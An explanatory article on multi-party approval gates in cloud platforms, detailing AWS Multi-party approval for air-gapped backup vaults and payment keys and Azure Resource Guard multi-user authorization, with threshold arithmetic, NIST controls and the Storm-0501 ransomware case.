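# Multi-party approval services on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and how AI agents meet them

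## What an approval gate adds to ordinary cloud permissions

Multi-party approval prevents a single account from completing a sensitive operation until other people have agreed to it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Multi-party approval for backup vaults and payment keys, Microsoft Azure offers Resource Guard with multi-user authorization, and Google Cloud offers Privileged Access Manager. All three add approval to an older permission system that decides each request separately and immediately.

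### How a cloud platform authorizes a call

Cloud customers use the data plane when they read a file or query a database, and the control plane when they create, change or delete the file store or database itself. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the control plane as the administrative interfaces for creating, reading, updating, deleting and listing resources. On Azure, all control plane requests go to one service, Azure Resource Manager, according to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*. A single control plane command can delete a store that holds years of records.

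The identity that makes the call is a principal, which may be a person, a program or an AI agent. Principals receive permissions through roles, which are named bundles of permissions. On Google Cloud, an administrator cannot grant a permission directly and must instead grant a role on a resource, which gives the principal every permission in the bundle. A role granted on a container, such as a project or an organization, also applies to every resource inside it, so one broad grant can cover many resources.

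AWS's *How IAM works* describes how Identity and Access Management (IAM) checks a request. AWS first authenticates the caller, called the principal. It then gathers the details of the request: the action, the resource, the principal and its policies, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. Then it evaluates the policies that apply. AWS denies requests by default. It allows an action if a policy explicitly allows it and any organization-wide limits also allow it, but one explicit denial anywhere overrides every allowance. The account's root user, the identity created with the account, is a partial exception because AWS generally allows its requests for the account's own resources. If AWS allows the request, the principal can go ahead.

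An ordinary permission check involves no waiting and no second person. An administrator can write elaborate conditions about the time of day or the caller's location, but the platform still decides using the information available at that moment about one caller and one request.

Suppose a hospital administrator's role lets her delete backup stores. She means to delete a test store but types the name of the production store. Her sign-in is genuine, her role permits the deletion and no policy forbids it, so the platform deletes the production backups. If no other copy exists, the hospital has nothing to restore from. A thief who has taken over her account, or a faulty program running under her role, could delete the same backups. The three calls can be identical in every respect that the platform checks.

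Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a real case on a larger scale. Criminals obtained an account with the highest administrator role at a large enterprise, copied data out of its Azure storage, deleted data and backups in bulk, and demanded a ransom. Some deletions failed at first because the company had put locks on its resources. An Azure lock overrides any user's permission to delete, but removing the lock is also a control-plane operation, which the stolen account was authorized to perform. The attackers removed several locks and carried on, since a lock only adds a step for an attacker whose account can remove it.

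### What changes when someone else must agree

An approval gate keeps a permitted caller from completing an operation until someone else agrees. The ordinary permission check already blocks callers who lack permission, so the gate only affects callers whose requests would otherwise succeed, such as the hospital administrator. The operation that the gate covers is the protected operation, the principal that asks to perform it is the requester, and anyone who accepts or rejects the request is an approver.

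Approval gates work differently on the three clouds. AWS's gate holds the operation itself and lets it run only after approval. Azure's requires a second permission, which the requester lacks and must get from whoever controls it. Google Cloud's gives the requester a temporary role to work within.

Approvers of a held operation can judge one named action on one named resource. If they approve a temporary role instead, the requester can use every permission in the role until it expires, including ones that no approver had in mind.

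Temporary roles are part of a wider practice called just-in-time access, in which a principal receives permissions on request and loses them after a fixed period. With standing access, by contrast, the principal holds the permissions all the time, so anyone who steals the account can use them at once. Under just-in-time access, a thief can at first only request them. The request need not involve another person. On Google Cloud, for example, the customer decides whether a request requires a justification, an approval or neither. Without approval, just-in-time access shortens the time during which an account is dangerous, but a thief can still request the role and receive it. Microsoft recommends role activation that is both time-based and approval-based for the people who manage backups.

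An approval gate also covers only operations on the plane where it is applied, whether that is the control plane or the data plane. Microsoft warns that a lock against deleting a database doesn't stop users from deleting the data inside it through queries. An approval requirement that covers only the deletion of the database wouldn't stop them either.

### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

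Every approval gate is based on separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests an action must not also authorize it. Organizations often apply this principle more broadly by dividing powers among roles in advance. On Azure, according to Microsoft, a Backup Contributor can create and manage backups but cannot delete the vault that holds them or give other people access. This division limits what each person can do, but each can still act alone within those limits, and it gives no protection against an account with authority over all the roles. An approval gate applies the rule to a single action when someone attempts it.

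The formal requirement comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of safeguards from which organizations choose. Control AC-3(2) requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that the organization itself lists. NIST also calls this two-person control and presents it as a way to reduce the risk from insiders. The mechanism must "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". An organization that lists few commands can satisfy the control and gain little from it. The wording is also ambiguous about whether the person who issues the command may count as one of the two.

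Two people can conspire to defeat separation of duties, which NIST describes as a defence against wrongdoing "without collusion". NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty of approval so that the same pair does not always act together. A small company may not have many people to rotate, because in a companion control on backups NIST expects those who carry out a deletion to have the skill to tell whether it fits the organization's policies.

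NIST used to say that organizations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response, wording that Tenable's *AC-3(2)* reproduces. NIST has since dropped this exemption and now tells organizations to consider the risk that dual authorization brings in such situations. Its most recent listed update to the catalogue, in August 2025, did not change the control. An organization therefore has to decide beforehand what happens if a dangerous process needs stopping and the second person is unavailable. One option is a separate NIST control, AC-3(10), the audited override, which lets named roles bypass the automatic controls under defined conditions, such as a threat to human life, and has the system record that they did so. However, an attacker who takes over an account with this override can get past the gate without an approver.

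### Choosing M and N

Cloud services often generalize the two-person rule to M of N, where N is the number of eligible approvers and M, the approval threshold, is the number who must agree. Raising M makes the gate harder to defeat, because an attacker who controls fewer than M approvers cannot get a request through. It also makes legitimate work easier to block, because no request can pass when more than N − M approvers are unavailable.

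Requiring more approvals makes a gate harder for an attacker to pass but stalls more legitimate requests. Suppose there are five approvers, each with an independent 1% chance that an attacker controls the account. The probability that the attacker controls at least M of the N accounts is the sum, for k from M to N, of C(N,k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(N−k), where C(N,k) is the number of ways to pick k accounts out of N. This is about 1 in 1,000 for two of five and about 1 in 100,000 for three of five. If each approver is also unreachable one time in ten, again independently, a two-of-five gate lacks enough approvers about once in 2,000 requests, and a three-of-five gate about once in 120. Requiring the third approval therefore makes it about a hundred times less likely that an attacker controls enough accounts, and nearly twenty times more likely that a request stalls. That is probably worthwhile for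 deleting a backup store, but it may not be for an operation that engineers need during an outage.

The weak point of this arithmetic is its assumption of independence. In the case that Microsoft investigated, the stolen administrator account let the criminals sign in as almost any user in the same tenant (Microsoft's term for a separate identity directory with its own users and administrators). If all the approvers' accounts had been in that tenant, the attackers could probably have met a threshold of two approvals, or even five. The threshold therefore means little until one knows who administers the approvers' accounts and whether that person could also be the requester.

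### Protections that work by the clock

Approval is often used alongside three other safeguards that have a similar purpose but work differently. One is soft delete, which makes data appear deleted to users but keeps it for a recovery period so that someone can restore it. Microsoft says Azure Backup keeps the deleted backup of a virtual machine for 14 extra days. Soft delete helps only if somebody notices the loss before the period ends and the attacker has not already switched the feature off, so Azure lets customers turn it on permanently.

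Immutability means that nobody, whatever their role, can alter or delete the data before a set date. The first measure suggested in the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* is to block every request to delete or alter a backup once it exists. The immutability setting also needs protection. Storm-0501 removed some of the victim's immutability policies along with the locks, but the remaining policies kept their data from being deleted. Azure's backup vaults let a customer lock the setting irreversibly, which stops an attacker from removing it but also stops the customer from undoing a mistaken choice.

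With a mandatory waiting period, the platform accepts a deletion request but does not carry it out until a fixed time has passed, so that someone can object. Microsoft's *Secure your backups, not just your data* recommends a similar measure called "delayed delete", in which a backup product keeps backups for a minimum time even when an authenticated caller asks to delete them. In practice, waiting periods and soft delete overlap. The difference is that a resource stays in service during a waiting period but is out of service after a soft delete.

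None of these safeguards involves a judgement about the particular request. This makes them dependable, because there is no approver to trick or bribe, but it also means they treat legitimate and malicious requests alike. Approvers can let a legitimate deletion through the same day. They can also block operations whose harm no recovery period can undo. Storm-0501, for example, copied the company's data before deleting it, and neither soft delete nor immutability can reverse that exposure. An approval gate could have helped prevent the copying only if it had covered the operations that opened the storage to outsiders.

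Microsoft ranks approval below the other protections for the narrower task of preventing backups from being deleted. Its scale for Azure backup vaults rates multi-user authorization alone as "Fair", and either soft delete or locked immutability as "Good". The top rating, "Excellent", requires multi-user authorization together with soft delete or immutability that nobody can turn off. This order makes sense because approval fails when the approvers make a mistake or lose control of their accounts, while a locked retention date does not depend on them.

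### Why backups came first

AWS launched Multi-party approval on 17 June 2025 with support for backup vaults (AWS, 2025), and Azure's multi-user authorization also guards critical operations on backup vaults. Special protection for backups predates the current form of either product. NIST has a separate control, CP-9(7), that requires dual authorization to delete or destroy backup information that an organization designates.

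The main reason is ransomware, in which criminals make data unusable and demand payment for its return. A victim with intact backups can refuse. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security company, covered 2,158 organizations hit in the previous year. Of those whose data the attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it and 48% paid (some did both). Attackers therefore go after the backups too. Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) reports that they tried to compromise backups in at least 82% of attacks in every industry surveyed, and that 57% of the attempts succeeded. Victims who lost their backups were almost twice as likely to pay, and their recovery bills were eight times higher. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and companies that lose their backups are probably worse defended in other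 ways too, so the eightfold gap overstates what the backups alone are worth, but the correction would have to be very large to make them unimportant.

Ordinary permissions also do little to protect backups that share sign-in arrangements with production systems, where, AWS points out, a single compromised credential can affect both. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, has not removed the problem. In the 2026 survey, 97% of the organizations whose attackers got in with compromised credentials had it running in some capacity, though Sophos suspects that many had not extended it to every system. Even complete coverage would only confirm who is making a request, so it would not stop the hospital administrator who types the wrong name.

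Waiting for two colleagues to approve a deletion does little harm in most cases, because companies seldom need to destroy a backup store within the hour. Delay can do more harm during recovery. The feature that AWS launched in June 2025 lets approvers authorize access to backups when the account that owns them has become inaccessible, and the company may be at a standstill until enough approvers respond.

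## AWS Multi-party approval for backup vaults and payment keys

AWS launched multi-party approval for companies that still have their backups but have lost the account that owns them. The service is part of AWS Organizations, which customers use to group and govern many AWS accounts. It covers only a short list of operations that AWS has chosen, and customers cannot add others, such as deleting a database. For backups, it controls who can access an isolated copy of the data. Other safeguards protect that copy from deletion.

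### The isolated copy and the way into it

AWS calls the isolated store a logically air-gapped vault. Accounts, permissions and encryption separate it from the customer's environment, whereas a literal air gap means having no network connection. AWS (2024) made these vaults generally available on 7 August 2024, with backup copies that are immutable and locked by default. A customer names the vault as a copy destination in its backup plan, and the copies are stored in accounts that AWS owns. An intruder who takes over the customer's account therefore does not control the account that holds the data.

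The customer's other accounts can restore directly from the vault once the owning account has shared it with them through AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM). Sharing it requires someone who can still use the owning account. After a takeover, the attacker may be the only one who can, leaving the company with intact backups it cannot reach. Multi-party approval gives the company another way to access those backups.

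AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends using two organizations. The primary organization holds the working accounts and the vaults. The customer creates a separate recovery organization, which holds the approval team and at least one recovery account. When the team approves a request from the recovery account, AWS Backup creates a "restore access backup vault" in that account. This vault mirrors the contents of the original but has no data of its own, so an attacker has nothing in it to alter or delete. Restores from it use the backup in the original vault.

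AWS describes this access point as a possible "back door" to the vault, and the approvers decide who may use it. If they approve the wrong request, they expose the data but do not lose it. Whoever controls the recovery account could restore a hospital's patient records onto a new server and read them.

AWS does not list sharing a vault through RAM, the ordinary way to give another account access, among the operations that multi-party approval protects. An attacker who controls the owning account could therefore probably share the vault with an outside account without anyone's approval. Customers who worry about this have to block it with ordinary permissions, such as an organization-wide limit on sharing.

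### From request to execution

Suppose the hospital has a team of five approvers, three of whom must approve a request. Criminals lock its staff out of the account that owns the vault. An engineer then signs in to the recovery account and calls the operation that creates a restore access vault.

AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* explains that the approval process begins only if the engineer already has the IAM permissions for the operation and the `mpa:StartSession` permission. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Multi-party approval* classes `StartSession` as a permission without a command of its own, so the engineer can open a session only by attempting a protected operation. Administrators can restrict the permission to particular operations and accounts. The requester can be a program or an AI agent, since AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* defines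 a requester as an "individual or entity".

If the check succeeds, AWS marks the operation as pending, opens an approval session that lasts up to 24 hours, and emails the approvers a link to the approval portal. Approvers enter this web application through IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for staff sign-ins. AWS advises customers to also send the link through another channel in case emails are slow. This is sensible for a hospital under attack, because its email may be down too.

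In the portal, each approver sees the principal that made the request, the account and region it came from, the requested operation, the time of the request, the session's status, and any comment from the requester. Most of this comes from AWS's own records and is hard to fake. But the requester writes the comment, and a thief using the engineer's account would write a plausible one, so an approver has to phone someone to find out whether the hospital really needs its backups.

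AWS counts a missing vote as a rejection, and a session fails if it doesn't receive enough approvals within 24 hours. Rejections don't block an operation that gets enough approvals. In the hospital's team, the operation runs on the third approval even if the other two approvers have rejected it or haven't yet opened the email. An approver who spots a problem therefore has to warn colleagues before they vote or get the team's administrator to cancel the session.

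After the third approval, AWS checks the engineer's permissions again and uses them to run the operation. The approvers add no permissions of their own, so they cannot expand what the engineer may do. The hospital can also stop a fraudulent request by removing the requester's permissions before the last vote, which makes the operation fail despite the three approvals.

AWS supports only automatic execution, so the engineer cannot confirm the operation before it runs. It might run twenty hours after the request, when circumstances have changed. This matters little for backup access, which the team can later revoke, but it would matter more if AWS extended the service to destructive operations.

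AWS does not email approvers the outcome. They can look it up in the portal, where they can retrieve sessions for up to one month, according to AWS's *View operation history*. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, keeps a fuller record of who approved, who rejected and who did not take part, and it distinguishes rejected sessions from expired ones. In AWS's sample log entry for a rejected session, the event name is `SessionApproved`, and only the status fields show the rejection. This may be a mistake in the sample, but if real entries look the same, an automated alarm based on the event name would count rejections as approvals.

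### The protected operations

AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed seven protected operations in May 2026, four for AWS Backup and three for AWS Payment Cryptography.

| Service | Protected operation | Effect once approved |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Backup | `CreateRestoreAccessBackupVault` | Opens access to an air-gapped vault from a recovery account |
| AWS Backup | `RevokeRestoreAccessBackupVault` | Withdraws that access |
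| AWS Backup | `AssociateBackupVaultMpaApprovalTeam` | Attaches an approval team to a vault |
| AWS Backup | `DisassociateBackupVaultMpaApprovalTeam` | Detaches the team from the vault |
| AWS Payment Cryptography | `ImportKey`, for root certificate public keys only | Installs a new root certificate |
| AWS Payment Cryptography | `AssociateMpaTeam` | Attaches an approval team to the import operation |
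| AWS Payment Cryptography | `DisassociateMpaTeam` | Detaches the team |

Four of the seven attach or detach the approval team itself. Requiring approval to detach the team matters because an attacker could otherwise detach it first and then proceed without approval. Similarly, the criminals in the Storm-0501 case deleted Azure locks that their stolen account was authorized to remove.

On 30 April 2026, AWS (2026) announced that multi-party approval also covered AWS Payment Cryptography, which manages the secret keys that protect card transactions. Customers could now require two or more people to approve the import of a root certificate. Payment companies need to send each other these keys, and one standard method, TR-34, uses certificates to prove the other party's identity. A system accepts a certificate if it traces back to a root certificate the system already trusts, so importing a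 new root determines whose certificates it will accept in later exchanges. A thief who installed his own root and also had permission to export keys could probably have the company's payment keys sent to a machine he controlled.

A program that imports a root certificate has to wait for approval. In the sequence AWS documents, the requester must include a comment for the approvers, and the call immediately returns a key marked `CREATE_IN_PROGRESS`. The program then has to keep checking the key's state, which becomes `CREATE_COMPLETE` after approval and `CREATE_FAILED` after a denial or a timeout. Both failures give the same message, "Approval session expired or was denied", so the program cannot tell from it which one occurred. Trying again requires a new import request, which opens a new session and sends the approvers another email.

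AWS's *AssociateMpaTeam* lists importing a root certificate as the only payment key action to which a customer can attach an approval team, so importing other keys requires only ordinary permissions. AWS also lists attaching a team as a protected operation, although its Payment Cryptography guide describes approval only for the import and for detaching the team.

### What guards against deletion

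None of the seven operations deletes a backup or an encryption key. Vault Lock, AWS's immutability setting, prevents the deletion of backups in an air-gapped vault. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, every such vault has Vault Lock in compliance mode, which administrators cannot switch off.

Ordinary backup vaults have this protection only if the customer turns it on, and Multi-party approval does not cover them. An administrator with the right permissions can delete unlocked backups in an ordinary vault without anyone else's approval. If that happened, the hospital would depend on the copies in its air-gapped vault, provided its backup plan had been sending them there.

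An attacker can also make a backup unreadable by deleting its encryption key. By default, AWS encrypts an air-gapped vault with a key that AWS owns, so the customer's administrators have no key to delete. Customers can instead use their own key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which gives them more control but also gives an attacker a key to try to delete. KMS enforces a waiting period of seven to 30 days before it deletes such a key. Nobody can use the key during that time, but an administrator can cancel the deletion and restore the key. If the hospital uses its own key, its safety therefore depends on somebody noticing a scheduled deletion within the waiting period. AWS also describes a design in which a dedicated account holds all the customer's backup keys, separate from the accounts that run its systems. Payment Cryptography likewise delays the deletion of its keys but does not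 ask for approval.

### Choosing the approvers

Approvers must be users in the customer's IAM Identity Center. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires a team to have at least three approvers and an approval threshold of at least two. AWS's command-line reference, *update-approval-team*, sets a maximum of 20 approvers. It also gives a minimum of one for both the approvers and the threshold, but this is probably only a check on the input's format, since *Create an approval team* uses "must" for the higher minimums. AWS's *Multi-party approval* guide (30 December 2025) sets a quota of ten teams per account.

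AWS emails the invitations, and every invited approver must sign in to the approval portal and accept within 24 hours before the team can start work. A single refusal leaves the team inactive. This rule is hard for large teams to meet. If each invitee independently had an 80% chance of accepting in time, everyone would accept 51% of the time in a team of three (the minimum size), 33% in a team of five, and about 1% in a team of 20 (the maximum). People who know an invitation is coming will do better than that, and AWS tells administrators to remind them. The rule's advantage is that all approvers have shown that their email and sign-in work before the team starts.

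AWS recommends placing the team in the separate recovery organization, which has its own Identity Center. An attacker who takes over the primary organization, as Storm-0501 took over its victim's tenant, would still need a second, unrelated set of credentials to lock the approvers out or vote in their names. This separation would achieve little if the same person at the hospital administered both organizations with the same laptop and password.

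The administrator connects the two organizations by sharing the team through RAM with the accounts that own vaults and with the recovery accounts. An administrator of each owning account then attaches the team to the vault. Both steps must happen before an emergency, because attaching the team requires access to the owning account, which an attacker may later seize.

AWS advises giving each person only one role, either requester, administrator or approver. It presents this as a security best practice, so the service may not enforce it. If a requester could also vote on a team that requires two approvals, the request would need only one other person's approval.

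An administrator cannot change an active team alone. According to AWS's *Update an approval team*, the existing team must approve a new member, a different threshold or even a new description in a 24-hour session. New members then have another 24 hours to accept their invitations, so a change can take up to 48 hours, during which the old team keeps working. Deleting the team also requires its approval. Administrators therefore cannot fill an active team with friendly approvers on their own, but they can choose the original members freely, so that choice deserves as much scrutiny as any later request.

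Changing the team's membership can also interrupt an emergency recovery. CloudTrail has a separate cancellation code for sessions that end because the team's configuration changed. A hospital that replaces an absent approver during a recovery may have to resubmit its access request.

### Stopping administrators from voting as approvers

Rules about team changes offer little protection against an administrator who can sign in as the approvers. In its December 2025 guide, AWS acknowledged that an Identity Center administrator might do this by changing the approvers' passwords. AWS strongly recommended an external identity provider, so that the people who run Identity Center would not also control the approvers' sign-ins.

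On 2 February 2026, AWS (2026) began requiring a one-time code for every vote. AWS said this was to prevent Identity Center administrators from impersonating approvers by resetting their credentials or changing how they authenticate. After choosing to approve or reject, the approver receives a six-digit code by email and has ten minutes and up to three attempts to enter it. On 27 May, AWS (2026) announced that AWS Backup required these codes for votes on air-gapped vaults, including in existing sessions, and that customers did not need to set anything up.

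An administrator might try to get around the code by changing an approver's email address in Identity Center. AWS seems to have anticipated this. A field in AWS's *MfaMethod* shows whether an approver's verification method still matches the identity source, and resyncing them requires a team update, which the team must approve. The new address would therefore probably receive no codes until the real approvers agreed to it.

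Codes are still available only by email. An attacker who can read the approvers' mailboxes gets the notification, the link and the code, and then needs only the approvers' sign-ins to vote. In many companies, one administrator can both reset sign-ins and open mailboxes. The codes therefore protect best when the approvers' email is run separately from their Identity Center accounts. A hospital that creates a recovery organization should consider giving its approvers mailboxes outside the main system as well.

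### How many approvers, and how many approvals

A team like the hospital's can work out which M and N to choose. Suppose each approver answers within 24 hours with probability 0.8 and approves legitimate requests, and an attacker controls each approver's account with probability 0.05. Assume the approvers are independent of one another in both respects.

For a threshold of two out of three, the chance that enough approvers answer is the chance that exactly two do plus the chance that all three do: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.384 + 0.512 = 0.896. The chance that the attacker controls enough accounts is the same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.8 and 0.95 in place of 0.2: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. The other rows follow the same way.

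| Threshold | Enough approvers answer in time | Attacker controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.26% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |

Requiring all three approvers on a team of three would make nearly half of all legitimate requests fail, which supports AWS's advice to set the threshold below the size of the team. Moving from two of three to three of five cuts failures of legitimate requests from 10.4% to 5.8% and reduces the attacker's chance of success to about a sixth of its previous level. It also requires recruiting two more people and keeping them available. As a team grows, the share of members who answer tends to settle near 80% and the share under an attacker's control near 5%, so a threshold of around 60% becomes less likely to block legitimate requests or let an attacker through.

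The assumption of independence is again the weak point. If there is also a 1% chance that an attacker takes over the system that manages all the approvers' identities, and so controls all their accounts, the attacker's overall chance rises to about 1.7% for two of three and 1.1% for three of five. The five-person team is then only about one and a half times as safe, down from six times, and most of the remaining risk comes from the shared system. At that point, separate administration of identities and email helps more than a sixth or seventh approver. The calculation is also less reliable if the approvers would all fall for the same false comment or take the same public holiday.

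### Keeping a rarely used team alive

The figure of 0.8 was an assumption, and a real team may do much worse. A hospital might need its recovery team once in several years, by which time some approvers will have changed jobs and others will have forgotten what the emails mean. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026), published on 5 March, introduced test approvals for this reason. An administrator starts a session with no real operation behind it and sees who responds. AWS recommends running this test every 90 days.

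The interval matches one of AWS's measures of inactivity. AWS's *Team health for Multi-party approval* treats a team as potentially unhealthy if an approver has not responded to any session in the last 90 days. AWS's list of terms instead calls an approver inactive after two or more missed sessions or if the approver's sign-in no longer works. Administrators also get a monthly email that shows which teams have inactive approvers and how many requests expired. The tests measure whether people answer, not whether they would notice a fraudulent request. If the test is always harmless and always approved, it may even teach people to approve without looking.

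If a team has too few active approvers to meet its threshold, it cannot approve the changes needed to fix it. The customer must open a case with AWS Support and supply the failed session, a new list of approvers and a description of the business impact. AWS's *Troubleshooting* says only that AWS will review the case and, if it agrees, explain how to recover the team. The same procedure applies if someone deletes the Identity Center instance behind the team, which stops every approver from voting. An administrator, or an attacker with an administrator's account, can therefore disable a team without winning a vote.

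AWS states that its personnel take no part in approving or denying the customer's requests, but its support staff decide whether a team without enough available approvers may have new ones. Someone who convincingly impersonates the customer could therefore use support to bypass the team, and AWS does not describe the checks meant to prevent this. Without this support process, however, a company whose approvers had all left could permanently lose access to its recovery route. For the hospital, the more immediate problem is time, because waiting on a support case would delay its recovery from a ransomware attack.

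### Dependence on Northern Virginia, and US government regions

AWS separates its geographical regions so that a fault in one need not affect the others, but approval teams can exist only in US East (N. Virginia). Teams there can protect vaults in other regions, so a hospital in Frankfurt relies on Virginia for every approval. AWS warns that problems in Virginia may delay approvals for resources in other regions. The Identity Center instance can be in a different region, and a fault there may prevent approvers from accessing the portal and delay their notifications.

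A company that runs its main systems in Northern Virginia is most at risk, since one regional fault could take down both its systems and the approvals it needs to recover them. It can reduce the risk by setting up restore access in advance, but this leaves open a way into the backups. The dependence also means that requester comments cross regions during a session, so a hospital should keep patient details out of them.

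AWS has given conflicting indications of whether Multi-party approval is available in GovCloud, its pair of regions for US government work. In AWS's launch post, *Amazon Backup adds new Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, Boya wrote that the service was available in every region that has AWS Organizations, which includes GovCloud. AWS also offers AWS Backup there and lists two differences from the commercial version, neither of which concerns approval. But the user guide refers to protecting resources in "any commercial Region", and AWS announced test approvals for "all AWS commercial regions", a term that excludes GovCloud. GovCloud accounts and sign-ins are also separate from those of the commercial regions, so an approval team in Northern Virginia probably could not serve it. A government customer should get AWS's confirmation before basing a recovery plan on Multi-party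 approval.

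## Azure Resource Guard and multi-user authorization

Unlike AWS, Azure does not keep a protected operation pending while approvers vote. For certain backup operations, its multi-user authorization requires a second permission that the backup administrator normally lacks. Approval therefore comes beforehand, when someone decides whether to grant that permission. Microsoft launched the feature in July 2022 for Recovery Services vaults, which store backups of resources such as virtual machines and file shares (Microsoft, 2022). According to Microsoft's *Generally Available*, the feature later became available for Backup vaults, which store backups of services such as managed PostgreSQL databases.

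### A second permission on a separate resource

The second permission is a role on a Resource Guard, a separate Azure resource that the customer creates. In Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, a backup administrator runs the vault and a security administrator owns the guard. When someone attempts a critical operation (Microsoft's name for a protected operation on a vault), Azure Resource Manager checks the caller's permissions on both the vault and the guard. The operation goes ahead only if the caller has both.

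The second check is needed because the ordinary backup roles are broad. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Storage* shows that a Backup Contributor is allowed to delete the link between a vault and its guard. Without the second check, an attacker with that role could remove the link and then the backups. Removing the link is a critical operation that no customer can exempt from the check, so the attacker would also need a role on the guard.

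Setting up multi-user authorization requires both administrators. The security administrator creates the guard and gives the backup administrator the Reader role on it, which lets them see the guard but not perform the operations it protects. The backup administrator then attaches the vault to the guard. A security team with no rights over the vaults therefore cannot impose multi-user authorization on them. Azure Policy, a service for checking resources against company rules, has ready-made rules from Microsoft that report vaults without multi-user authorization but do not switch it on.

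Journey of the Geek's *Protecting Azure Backups with Resource Guard* (2022) describes one independent test in which the guard worked. A practitioner put the guard in a different tenant from the vault and signed in as a test user with extensive rights over the vault. The user could not change a backup policy without also signing in to the guard's tenant and having authorization on the guard. The test covered only one configuration, and Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* advises every customer to run such a test after setup. A role granted on the guard by mistake would let operations through with no visible sign of a fault, so the test is worth doing.

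### What happens to a refused call

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when a backup administrator without the role tries a critical operation. *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*, a Microsoft training page, states that the attempt "generates a request that requires Resource Guard owner approval" and that the request includes details of the operation. That would make Azure's control much like AWS's. But Microsoft's conceptual guide states that the operation simply fails, and its configuration guide gives an example in which an administrator tries to disable immutability and gets an error about insufficient permissions on the Resource Guard.

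The programming interfaces support the second account. Microsoft's *az dataprotection resource-guard* lists seven commands, which create, delete, list, show and update guards, list their protected operations, and unlock an operation. None of them submits, lists or approves a request. The unlock command's `operation-requests` parameter only names the operations that the caller wants to unlock. According to Microsoft's *Unlock-AzDataProtectionResourceGuardOperation*, which documents the equivalent PowerShell command, the caller must have access to the guard before running the command.

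The call that changes a backup policy in a Recovery Services vault has no approval state either. Microsoft lists three kinds of response: success, "accepted", and an error. Microsoft describes the operation as asynchronous, so "accepted" means that Azure may finish the work after it answers the call. A program that receives this response should check whether the work has finished rather than wait for someone to approve the call.

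The explanation is in a note further down the training page. The approval request starts in Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM), the just-in-time access service within Microsoft's identity system, where the backup administrator has to ask for a role on the guard. Attempting an operation on the vault therefore doesn't alert an approver. If the hospital's administrator tries to delete a backup on Friday evening, sees an error and goes home expecting a colleague to approve it, nothing will happen over the weekend.

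This arrangement also limits what an approver can judge. In PIM, the approver sees that someone wants a role on a guard, along with whatever explanation or ticket number the customer's settings require, whereas an AWS approver sees the operation that will run. The requester writes the explanation, as on AWS.

### The critical operations

The table combines Microsoft's conceptual guide, its training page and its configuration guide. When a vault is attached to a Resource Guard, "mandatory" operations require a role on the guard. The security administrator can exempt "optional" operations, but the exemption applies to every vault attached to that guard.

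| Critical operation | Recovery Services vault | Backup vault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable soft delete | Mandatory (also covers other security features) | Mandatory | Ends the recovery period for deleted backups |
| Remove multi-user authorization | Mandatory | Mandatory | Detaches the vault from the guard |
| Delete protection, or "Delete backup instance" on Backup vaults | Optional | Optional | Stops backing up an item and deletes its backups |
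| Modify policy | Optional | Not listed | Shortens retention or makes backups less frequent |
| Modify protection | Optional | Not listed | Adds a new policy with shorter retention or less frequent backups |
| Stop backup and retain data | Optional | Not listed | Ends new backups but keeps the old ones |
| Disable immutability | Optional | Not listed | Removes an immutability setting that nobody has locked |
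| Get backup security PIN | Optional | Not listed | Changes the PIN for the backup agent on the customer's own servers |
| Modify encryption settings | Optional | Not listed | Changes the customer's encryption key or switches to one |
| Delete hybrid container | Optional | Not listed | Deletes the vault's records of the customer's own backup servers and their backups |
| Restore | Optional, off by default | Not listed | Recovers data from a backup |

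The conceptual guide omits the last three operations, which come from the training page. The list for Backup vaults may also have grown. Microsoft's configuration guide gives "Delete backup instance" as the only operation that a customer can exempt for Backup vaults, but its newer best-practice guidance describes policy changes, restores and encryption changes as protected without distinguishing between the two kinds of vault. A customer can check which operations a particular guard covers with the `list-protected-operations` command, which takes the type of vault as a parameter. Microsoft recorded no change to multi-user authorization in its Azure Backup release notes for 2026 up to October, so the documents probably differ more because they were updated unevenly than because the product changed recently.

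The gap for Backup vaults matters most for retention. If the guard does not cover policy changes there, an attacker could shorten how long a PostgreSQL backup is kept without going through the guard. The API reference offers only indirect evidence that these changes are not covered. The policy call for Recovery Services vaults accepts an extra authorization header, which a caller can use for a guard in another tenant, but Microsoft's *Backup Policies* lists no such header for Backup vaults in the 2026-03-01 version of the API. A customer can test this by trying to shorten retention on a vault that holds nothing important.

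Multi-user authorization covers only operations on backups held in the vault. An administrator with ordinary permissions can still delete the hospital's production database or virtual machines without anyone's agreement. Snapshots that Azure keeps outside the vault for quick recovery also appear to be unprotected, because Microsoft limits the feature to "vaulted backups". The feature preserves the backups needed for recovery, but a company still needs other controls to prevent an outage.

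### Whether restoring should need approval

Microsoft gives conflicting advice about restores. Its training page recommends the default settings for production, which do not protect restores with Resource Guard. Its best-practice guidance recommends treating restores as critical operations because they can expose sensitive data. An account with the Backup Operator role cannot delete backups but can restore them, so someone who stole such an account at a hospital could read patient records.

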